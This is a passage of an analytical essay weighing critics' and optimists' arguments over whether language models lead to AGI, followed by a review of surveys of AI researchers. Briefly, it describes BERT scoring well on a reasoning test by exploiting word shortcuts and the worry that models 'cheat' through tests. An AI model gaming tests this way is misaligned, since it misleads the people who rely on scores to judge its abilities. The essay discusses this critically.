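The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender object to the idea that a program proficient at "predicting words from other words" could do science on its own or fix social services. Their main complaint, in Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, is that AGI has no clear meaning and serves as an excuse for huge spending. But the remark about prediction is one that many critics make, and it can stand as an argument of its own:

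- Chatbots predict words from other words.
- A program that is good at predicting words is not, for that reason, good at anything else.
- So there is no reason to credit chatbots with general abilities.

The claim that a language model predicts the next word describes pretraining well, but it is out of date as a description of the whole training method. Reinforcement learning favours outputs that solve the problem, whether or not a human would have written them. The finished model still produces text one piece at a time, but that doesn't show how capable it is, just as making one move at a time doesn't show how well a chess program plays.

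The other premise is true, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because training can produce something very different from what it rewards. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced people who can prove theorems. Similarly, training on prediction may produce a network that can add.

Training may also produce a network that relies on a shortcut. In 2019, Niven and Kao studied BERT, an early language model that did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. When they added a negated version of each item, so that particular words no longer predicted the answer, BERT's score fell to chance. The training method could have produced either real reasoning or a shortcut, and only a better test showed which BERT had learned.

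### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that meaning cannot be learned from text alone, however much of it there is. They call the marks or sounds of a language its form, and they define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation consists of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding e means working out i. Text contains many examples of e but never i, so they conclude that a system trained only on text has too little information to learn how the two match up.

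They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can still pass for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. But when a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

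Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One answer began "Take one stick and punch the bear". They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and its answers included seven, six and ten. They wrongly argued that no pure language model could do such sums. Larger models trained in the same way learned to add small numbers, and today's models do far harder mathematics. Apparently text contains enough information for a model to learn arithmetic. A defender of the octopus argument therefore needs to explain which abilities models cannot learn from text, and why these differ from arithmetic.

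Part of their answer was that people constantly say new things about a changing world, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a learner can also generalise, as a child who has learned to add can work out a new sum without having memorised the answer.

The argument also covers less than most people who cite it suppose, because Bender and Koller consider only a system that learns from nothing but form. They accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with photographs, or from data about whether a conversation succeeded. In another of their thought experiments, a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub has to run one, without ever having been shown what a program does. They concede that some of that code includes tests listing inputs and correct outputs, which would give a suitably equipped learner a partial link to meaning.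 Developers now go much further by letting models run code and learn from the results. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it does not apply to a system such as Astra.

Whether a language model understands anything may not matter for AGI, depending on the definition. Bender and Koller thought that if systems trained only on text learned to translate as well as those trained on translations, one might have to conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could say the same about any task that machines master, including most paid work. Under OpenAI's definition, a system that did most paid work would be AGI whether or not it understood anything. Bender and Koller thought that language models might become important components of a full solution, but denied that the models of the time were close to one.

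The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means random, and the paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other matters, such as the biases that models pick up from the web and the cost of training them. Its claim that models have no access to meaning relies on the octopus paper's argument, so citing the two papers as separate authorities counts that argument twice.

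The 2021 paper also asks, about the path to AGI, whether models that "cheat" their way through tests of understanding have taught researchers anything, or have misled them while better ideas went unexplored. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has similarly said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", an older remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revived in October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. This is hard to check because nobody can see what the field would have discovered otherwise. The suspicion of cheating is easier to assess. It was reasonable for BERT, but it cannot explain a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, because there was no published solution to copy.

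### LeCun's error argument

Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was for years chief AI scientist at Meta. His argument is mathematical. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, declared that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed". "Autoregressive" means that the model produces one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and then reads its own output before producing the next. Written out in full, the argument is:

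- Each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
- This probability is the same at every step and does not depend on earlier steps.
- Once an answer has gone wrong, it never recovers.
- So an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

If the error rate e is 0.01, a single step is right 99% of the time, and two steps are both right 0.99 × 0.99 = 98% of the time. A hundred steps are all right 37% of the time, and a thousand steps 0.004% of the time. The table shows the effect of lowering the error rate.

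| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Cutting the error rate e to a tenth lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this to reach almost the opposite of LeCun's conclusion. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks like the end of progress on a short test, but it raises the length of task that a model completes half the time from about 69 steps to about 690. The formula therefore sets no fixed limit on what LLMs can do unless e cannot keep falling, which LeCun would also need to show.

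The formula also implies that a novelist could never finish a chapter. Novelists make mistakes in something like one word in every hundred, and under the formula each mistake would spoil the book for good. In practice, most of the mistakes don't matter, and the writer goes back and fixes the rest.

### Errors that cluster, don't matter or get fixed

Miranda (2026) says in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct and that the dispute is over whether its assumptions describe the systems people use. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun has admitted that independence between errors is a strong assumption. The invented figures below show how much depends on the assumptions. In every row, the model goes wrong at an average rate of 1% per step.

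| What the errors are like | Chance of success after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent, and always fatal | 0.004% |
| All concentrated in one task out of ten | 90% |
| Fatal only at one step in twenty | about 60% |
| Open to correction, with a 20% chance at each later step | 95% |

In the row with concentrated errors, the model misinterprets one task in ten and makes errors at 10% of that task's steps. Its average error rate is still 1%, but the other nine tasks have no errors, so they succeed at any length.

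Many errors are harmless because a question usually has many acceptable answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that every wrong token is fatal only if the output has to match a target exactly. In ordinary language, an error is fatal if it commits the model to a wrong meaning that it can't recover from. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk comes from a small number of key tokens. If only 50 tokens in a 1,000-token text are critical and each has a 1% error rate, the probability that the whole text is sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, as shown in the table.

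Correction makes the biggest difference. Miranda suggests modelling it with two states, on track and off track. If the model goes off track with probability e at each step and gets back on with probability r, then it is on track for a fraction r/(e + r) of a long run. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, that is 95%, and the figure does not fall as the task gets longer. Setting r to zero gives LeCun's formula. A contributor to the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* pointed out that models sometimes write down a wrong answer and then correct it, which shows that r is above zero but not that it is large enough to be useful.

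Dependence between errors can also make failure more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their earlier mistakes, and that larger models are no less prone to this. In a simple mathematical model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), the failure rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate without earlier errors and c measures how much earlier errors contaminate new steps. If c is 0.01, the failure rate nearly triples over a hundred steps. By making further errors more likely, contamination can ruin an answer that could still have been saved, but it makes no difference if the first error was already fatal.

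Measurements of older models support this worry. *LongProc* (2025) used the constant-error formula to predict models' accuracy on longer outputs from their accuracy on outputs of one and two thousand tokens. Performance was generally worse than predicted. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors on repetitive tasks accumulated faster than independent errors would. This typically began at lengths of 10 to 300, so the models had not run out of room for text. LeCun was right that long outputs were a serious weakness, and his formula underestimated how much accuracy fell for some models.

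### What long agent runs show

LeCun also said that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)", but developers have since reduced it a great deal. METR measures the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human professional. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and may have been growing faster more recently. If the chance of a fatal error is the same in every minute of work, each doubling means that the error rate has halved. The error rate should not have kept falling like this if the problem were unfixable.

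Several changes help models with long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that models that reason in writing before they answer are much less affected by their own earlier mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) found that accuracy still drops quickly on long chains of easy steps, and that the best remedy is to split the task into small isolated pieces. Checking helps most where a computer can do it. A model that makes mistakes can still produce a flawless formal proof, because a proof checker rejects invalid lines and the model tries again. LeCun's argument should be strongest for formal proofs, since one invalid line makes a proof worthless.

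Few jobs have anything like a proof checker, and a 50% success rate is poor by most workplaces' standards. If an agent completes half of all five-hour tasks and its error rate is constant, it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about four minutes. Sceptics can fairly point out that a long time horizon is weak evidence that a company could leave the agent unsupervised.

At a New York University seminar in September 2025, LeCun repeated that LLMs are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. He could reply that written reasoning, proof checkers and agent loops amount to the major redesign he asked for. His argument would then apply only to the bare models of 2024 and leave open whether their successors lead to AGI.

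LeCun also argued in his slides that an LLM cannot really reason, because it does the same amount of computation for each token whether the question is easy or hard. This limits an answer that is one token long, but a model that writes out its working can do more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens.

### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet's criticism is more about how to interpret test scores than about how the network produces them. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he defined a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, rather than by its skill at a particular task. Imagine two equally strong chess players, one of whom learned in a hundred games while the other needed ten million. Most people would expect the quick learner to do better at an unfamiliar game.

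It follows that developers can raise a model's skill with enough training data, and that a high score on a familiar kind of test is weak evidence of general intelligence. This seems right, and it explains why ARC tests use puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. Whether LLMs learn inefficiently is a separate empirical question, and the evidence on it has shifted. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues reported scores of about 85% and 70% for two leading models on the ARC tests but could not tell whether the models were reasoning better or had become good at that type of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 was a better check because it counted moves in unfamiliar games. Astra, using OpenAI's own harness, needed fewer moves than the median human on nearly every level.

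Astra could do this only after training on vastly more text than any person reads. LeCun calculated that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the training text of a typical 2024 LLM. An LLM may thus learn a new game from a few attempts, yet have been extremely slow to acquire the abilities it uses to do so. Whether that slowness matters depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means doing what people can do, the amount of training doesn't matter. If it means learning any skill as efficiently as a human, as ARC Prize defines it, the answer depends on whether the initial training counts as part of the learning.

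### Does lower loss lead to general intelligence?

People who think scaling will be enough also argue from how the technology works, and their argument has gaps too:

- As developers have used more computing power and data, the loss (a model's average penalty for its predictions) has fallen in a regular way.
- It will continue to fall.
- A model with a low enough loss will have general intelligence.
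- So scaling will lead to AGI.

There is strong evidence that loss has fallen predictably as computing power has grown. According to Sarma and colleagues, the pattern has held over several orders of magnitude. The pattern is a power law, so multiplying the computing power by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same fraction. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, for example, ten times as much computing cuts it by only 11%, and halving it takes about a million times as much. Loss also has a floor above zero, because even a perfect model could not always predict a writer's next word.

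A pattern that has held so far may not continue. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that models will have used up the stock of good public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032. Developers hope to replace it with model-generated text, but it is unclear whether that can fully take its place.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from low loss to general intelligence. Loss is an average over all words, and most words are easy to predict. Suppose one word in a thousand-word text is the answer to a hard problem. A model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9 on that word, while a model that gives it a probability of one has a loss of zero. Solving the problem therefore reduces the average loss by only 0.0069, which would be easy to miss. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could reduce the average by more, even if the ability to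 solve the problem is more important.

Abilities can also change while the loss stays the same. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ only because of the harness, and no scaling law for text prediction covers the harness's effect.

LeCun's arithmetic also shows how steady progress can look like a sudden leap. On a task of 100 steps that allows no errors, a model that gets 95% of steps right succeeds 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many "emergent" abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of this kind of all-or-nothing scoring, and that the jumps disappeared under smoother measures. This weakens the claim that scaling suddenly produces new abilities, but also the sceptic's claim that a score near zero shows a model isn't making progress.

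People who believe current AI leads to AGI can point to past progress. As language models' loss has fallen, their performance has improved in coding, mathematics, medicine and many other subjects, and it is reasonable to expect more improvement. But that expectation is based on experience, and there is no theory for predicting which ability will come next or whether some will never come.

Both camps could also be partly right, since LLMs might be unable to become AGI but able to help researchers invent a method that leads to it. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism on which LLMs could not even help in this way, because inventing a new architecture would take creative leaps that current systems cannot reliably make. "Do LLMs lead to AGI?" can therefore mean two things, and a good argument against one may not apply to the other.

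### What researchers say is missing

Many researchers who doubt that scaling is enough to reach AGI name a feature that people have and LLMs lack. Their argument works only if AGI requires that feature and developers can neither add it to an LLM nor work around its absence. Critics usually spend most of their effort showing that LLMs lack the feature, which is easier than showing that the other two conditions hold.

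LeCun thinks language models lack a world model. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he describes this as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the resulting state. A machine with such a model can plan by simulating actions before taking them. His Harvard slides give the example of travelling from an office in New York to Paris. The traveller first plans to get to the airport, then plans how to get there by finding a taxi, then plans to go down to the street to find one, without working out every muscle movement in advance. LeCun thinks machines must learn world models largely from video and other sensory data. He proposes a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), which predicts an abstract summary of what will happen and ignores unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf.

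To show how much text leaves out, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as an LLM gets in training. He multiplies 16,000 waking hours by two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, to get about 10¹⁵ bytes. Much of that data is repetitive, though. The calculation shows that children and LLMs learn from very different material, but not that vision is necessary for intelligence, since children who are born blind still learn to reason and plan.

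Marcus also wants explicit models of the world, built partly from symbols and rules. The unresolved argument over Astra's code-like notes is about whether an LLM can acquire such models without special parts.

Continual learning means learning from experience after training has ended. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that LLMs are a dead end, partly because they imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel a month later that agents could not yet do an employee's work, in part because they don't remember what people tell them. Agents can keep notes, which may be enough for remembering a customer's preferences, but it is less clear that notes can replace the judgement people develop over years in a job.

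Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, lists memory and planning among the things current systems lack, but he still wants to push scaling as far as it will go. In December 2025 he said that scaled-up versions of current systems would at least be a key component of AGI and might be all of it, though he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

Ilya Sutskever thinks the main problem is generalisation. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people and need many more examples to learn something. Chollet's criticism is also about sample efficiency.

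Sutskever is also the clearest example of someone changing position. He was one of the most influential advocates of scaling, and Hanna and Bender recall that as OpenAI's chief scientist he led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI". By November 2025 he was saying that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research, though he still expected AI to surpass people. Karpathy moved in the other direction on a narrower point, the usefulness of coding agents. He was dismissive of them in October 2025, but in January 2026 he wrote that they were doing about 80% of his coding.

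LeCun's slides from 2024 listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things LLMs are not good for. Mathematics and tool use no longer belong on that list, but his diagnosis in April 2026 was the same. He may still be right about world models, since the limitation could exist even if he was wrong about its symptoms. But his theory predicted failures that did not occur, so it deserves less confidence than it did in 2024. LeCun has never doubted that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain, so his criticism of LLMs is not an argument that AGI is impossible.

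### Why people with the same knowledge disagree

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, have an explanation for why technical facts do not end the argument. They think that prominent debates about the future of AI are largely philosophical disagreements about history and technological change. They call those who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and say that anyone taking a side has to answer three questions, openly or by assumption:

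- Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell if it were?
- How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

They explain the last of these as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. Progress keeps accelerating if innovations make further innovation easier more quickly than new obstacles appear, and slows down if the obstacles grow faster.

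Forecasters can easily mistake a curve that fits past data for a law, whether they expect growth to accelerate or level off. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noted how regularly coal extraction had doubled. He extended the pattern to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, prefers S-shaped curves, which level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected the share of users to settle at about 72%. The share in the United States is now about 92%.

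The thesis is convincing for the questions Fisher and Severini chose, but it covers only part of the AGI debate. They say that many disputes about whether current technology can scale up are highly technical, and that the public has good reason to defer to experts on them. Their claim that their three questions are not open to scientific proof also seems too strong. Nobody can prove that innovation will speed up, but forecasts can fail ordinary tests, as Modis's did.

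They also place a heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who supposedly have to show that technology as a whole will keep growing exponentially. But expecting AGI soon requires assuming only enough progress in one field, and a sceptic who is confident that AGI is far off must also say what will stop it.

Sarma and colleagues agree that differing definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement. One of their key findings is that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, "often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk". The summary gives no figures for how often this happens. Researchers directed, checked and revised the report, but LLMs wrote most of the first draft. So the finding is best read as an informed observation, though it is consistent with the public quarrels among leading researchers.

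People can disagree in this way and still be rational. Suppose two engineers agree that a new result is three times as likely if current methods lead to AGI as if they don't. If one initially thought there was a 10% chance that current methods lead to AGI, that engineer should now think 25%, while one who started at 60% should now think 82%. They interpret the same evidence in the same way but still disagree widely because they began with different beliefs about how hard intelligence is to build.

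Those beliefs may also influence where people work. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggests that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. If so, engineers at those companies gained their expertise partly because they were already optimistic. Likewise, some academics may have stayed away because they were already unimpressed.

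Sarma and colleagues divide the remaining disagreement into three parts: whether scaling current methods will be enough, how quickly AI will spread through the economy, and how quickly it will improve once it reaches human level. On the first, they say that higher test scores alone will settle little, because most people in both camps already expect them. They expect to learn more from models whose training costs $10 billion or more. If those models can handle unfamiliar problems, questions about cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps, the case that scaling is enough will be much stronger. If they still fail despite the extra computing power, there will be a much stronger case that AGI requires something besides scale.

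## What do surveys of AI researchers show about AGI and current methods?

AI researchers have answered many survey questions about AGI, but only one large survey appears to have covered whether scaling up current methods will produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran that survey and published it with a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). About three quarters of respondents thought scaling was unlikely to be enough.

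The other large surveys asked related questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) asked whether AGI is inevitable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a survey run by the research group AI Impacts, asked when machines will outdo people, by whatever method. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel, known as LEAP, whose members make new forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers on AGI from last spring.

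| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered (and response rate, where known) | Question | Answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Between summer 2024 and March 2025 | 475 people, 67% of them academics | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" produce AGI? | 76% unlikely or very unlikely | "Current approaches" is vague |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers (4.3% of those invited) | Is AGI "inevitable"? | 51% agree, 24% disagree, 25% neither | No definition and no date |
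| Grace and colleagues, on tasks | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 1,714 of 2,778 authors (15%) | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 | The answer depends heavily on wording |
| Grace and colleagues, on occupations | Same | 774 of the same 2,778 | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2116 | Same |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | A panel of experts chosen by the organisers | Will most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; if so, 2050 | Forecasts a vote by the panel |

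All of these people answered before the AI results of autumn 2026.

### Will scaling be enough?

Francesca Rossi, then president of AAAI, gathered 24 experienced researchers to write the report. The association also invited its whole community to answer questions on the report's 17 topics. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. More than half were in North America.

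Most respondents (76%) thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, a result that O'Donovan and colleagues quote and the press has often repeated. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

The 76% may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% of them, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents about 200 people.

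That is still enough to show a clear majority, unless those who replied differed greatly from those who didn't. If doubters of scaling were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, halving their 76% to correct for this would leave 38 against 24, making their true share 61%. The majority would disappear only if doubters were more than three times as likely to reply.

The wording is a bigger problem because respondents could interpret "current AI approaches" differently. A respondent who did not count reinforcement learning, tools and the harness could answer "unlikely" and still expect a system with all three to become AGI. The same answer would be much more pessimistic coming from someone who did count them.

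When asked what share of symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, human-level reasoning would need, 61.8% of respondents said at least half. This suggests that many of them doubted the basic design of LLMs and not just their size. But AAAI's community may be unusually inclined to think so. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, points out in *FAQ* (2025) that AAAI's conference covers a wider range of AI topics than the leading machine-learning conferences. AAAI's members are more likely to know the alternatives to neural networks and to have built a career on one.

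The 76% figure is therefore good evidence that, around the winter of 2024, most respondents from a broad academic community doubted that scaling would be enough to produce AGI. It doesn't show that they thought AGI was impossible or far away, because they weren't asked about either.

### Is AGI inevitable?

The UCL team wanted to hear from ordinary AI researchers, not only famous ones. They collected 43,325 papers posted to an online preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of the papers' authors, chosen at random. Of those whose answers they analysed, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 71% had a doctorate. The team offered the survey only in English and did not pay participants.

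Just over half of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, and warn that the answers depend on how each person understood the term. The word "inevitable" also makes the answers hard to interpret, because someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 90% could disagree, while someone who expects it in the year 2400 could agree.

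This result is compatible with AAAI's, though the two seem to conflict, because the same person can hold both views. LeCun, for example, thinks that LLMs are doomed and that machines will eventually surpass people. If the two surveys had polled the same population, at least 27% of it would have held both views, because 76% and 51% add up to 127%. People who quote the 76% as if it meant "most experts don't believe in AGI" leave out this group.

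Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. When asked to name their biggest worry about AI, 10% of those who disagreed that AGI is inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who agreed. For existential risk or alignment, the figures were 1% and 5%. The survey cannot show whether the researchers' beliefs about AGI came before these attitudes or after them.

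Because so few of those asked replied, the 51% is also less reliable than the sample size suggests. If people who think AGI is inevitable were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true figure would be 34%. If they were half as likely, it would be 68%. Nobody knows whether either happened. Unlike AAAI's majority, this one could disappear if the two groups differed only slightly in how likely they were to reply.

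Tech Brew (2025), an online news outlet, noted another limitation when the first results came out: the fieldwork was over before reasoning models arrived.

Another survey, published in 2025, asked 303 researchers in language processing, machine learning, cognitive science and related fields about the concept of intelligence. They agreed most on generalisation, adaptability and reasoning as criteria, and only 29% regarded the language systems of the time as intelligent. Only 16% said that building intelligent systems was a goal of their research, and they were more likely than the others to think that current systems were already intelligent. Many researchers who work on language models are evidently not trying to build AGI, so those who answer a poll about AGI may be judging a goal they don't pursue.

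### When could machines do every task?

The AI Impacts team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people responded. The team defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether the machines could exist, not whether anyone would use them. The definition covers machines that work by any method, so the answers are not evidence about scaling.

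Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, then averaged the curves. The average curve reached a probability of 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

Another group of respondents, chosen at random, answered a question about the "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

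The dates given for the two questions are 69 years apart, though the answers ought to be nearly the same. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, such as examining patients, deciding whether to operate and making the incision. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, there seems to be nothing left for a human surgeon to do. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found large gaps, of 75 and 104 years.

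Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they point out some differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who fears a world war or a ban on AI research would therefore give a later date for occupations. This probably explains some of the 69-year gap, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

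The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it, so the hardest case they could imagine was fresh in their minds when they reached the main question. The other group did not have to think of the hardest task first.

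The word "occupation" may also bring to mind more than a list of tasks. People who picture a head teacher at work may think of responsibility, judgement and dealing with the unexpected, which they probably won't think of when they picture machines doing "tasks" one by one.

Averaging can then turn a modest difference in opinion into a huge difference in dates. In a hypothetical group of ten respondents, six are sure that machines will do everything by 2040, and four are sure that this won't happen before 2150. The average probability for 2040 is 60%, so the group's 50% date is no later than 2040. If a change of wording moves two people from the first camp to the second, the average for 2040 falls to 40% and the group's 50% date jumps to 2150 or later, although eight of the ten have not changed their minds. Real respondents are less extreme, but averaging their answers has the same kind of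 effect. This fits the actual results, where the dates for a 10% chance are only ten years apart.

Wording had a large effect even within the question about HLMI. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities and estimated the years, such as how long it would take for the chance to reach 50%. The other half saw fixed years and estimated the probabilities. The first version gave a 50% chance in 17 years, or about 2040, and the second in 34 years, or about 2057. One possible reason is that people answering the first version may assume the chance will reach 50% at some point, while those answering the second can enter a low number for every year.

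The 2047 date comes from combining these two versions. With the question about occupations included, the survey's 50% dates run from about 2040 to 2116, depending on how the team asked the question. Surveying more people would not narrow this range, because a large sample cancels out errors that differ from person to person but not an error that the wording causes in everyone.

The survey is more useful for showing change, because the team kept the questions nearly identical. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Respondents from the two conferences also polled in 2022 gave much the same answers as everyone else, so adding new conferences doesn't explain the change.

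### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Most of the criticism has been about other questions in the same survey. Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the version of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers, several of which would also be reasons to doubt the dates for HLMI.

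Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that some told respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. A question about the long-run effects of HLMI did include this assumption, but the three versions of the extinction question did not, and they produced similar numbers.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analysing risk carefully. He is surely right, since Grace estimates that the whole survey takes 15 minutes. The dates respondents gave are also quick guesses, though by well-informed people. Grace herself calls them rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She defends using them because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

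Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer such emails from strangers. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior and keener to be heard. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. Mitchell also objected that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Including them could well change the answers about which risks matter most, though it's less obvious that it would change the predicted date for HLMI.

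Other critics suspected that people worried about AI had answered the survey in disproportionate numbers, or that the team wanted to please its funders, some of whom support the effective altruism movement and its campaigns on AI risk. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because of the content. The best evidence against the first suspicion is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as respondents overall, 5%. On the suspicion about funders, she says that the money was easy to raise and that much of it went to paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

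Her team also checked for under-represented groups. Women were about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely. Since people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner, a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions because doing so treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The UCL team says in a summary of its own survey, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, that the researchers' views were valuable "not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about how people close to the technology see its risks. This is a sensible way to read any of these surveys. But the statement that AGI is inevitable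 is also a prediction, and a vaguer one than a date for HLMI. The AI Impacts survey at least defines what respondents are predicting, and the probabilities they give show how unsure each of them is.

Grace in turn criticises the UCL survey for its response rate of 4%, compared with 15% for her own. O'Donovan's team gives its rate as 7.6%. Both figures for the UCL survey are correct, since 7.6% of those invited started it and 4.3% were included in the analysis. Grace's survey did better on both measures, with 15% starting and 14% reaching the end.

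The two teams' best-known results on extinction can also be reconciled. Only 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry, while the median AI Impacts respondent put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and a near certainty of widespread misinformation could reasonably name misinformation as the greater worry.

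### A standing panel of forecasters

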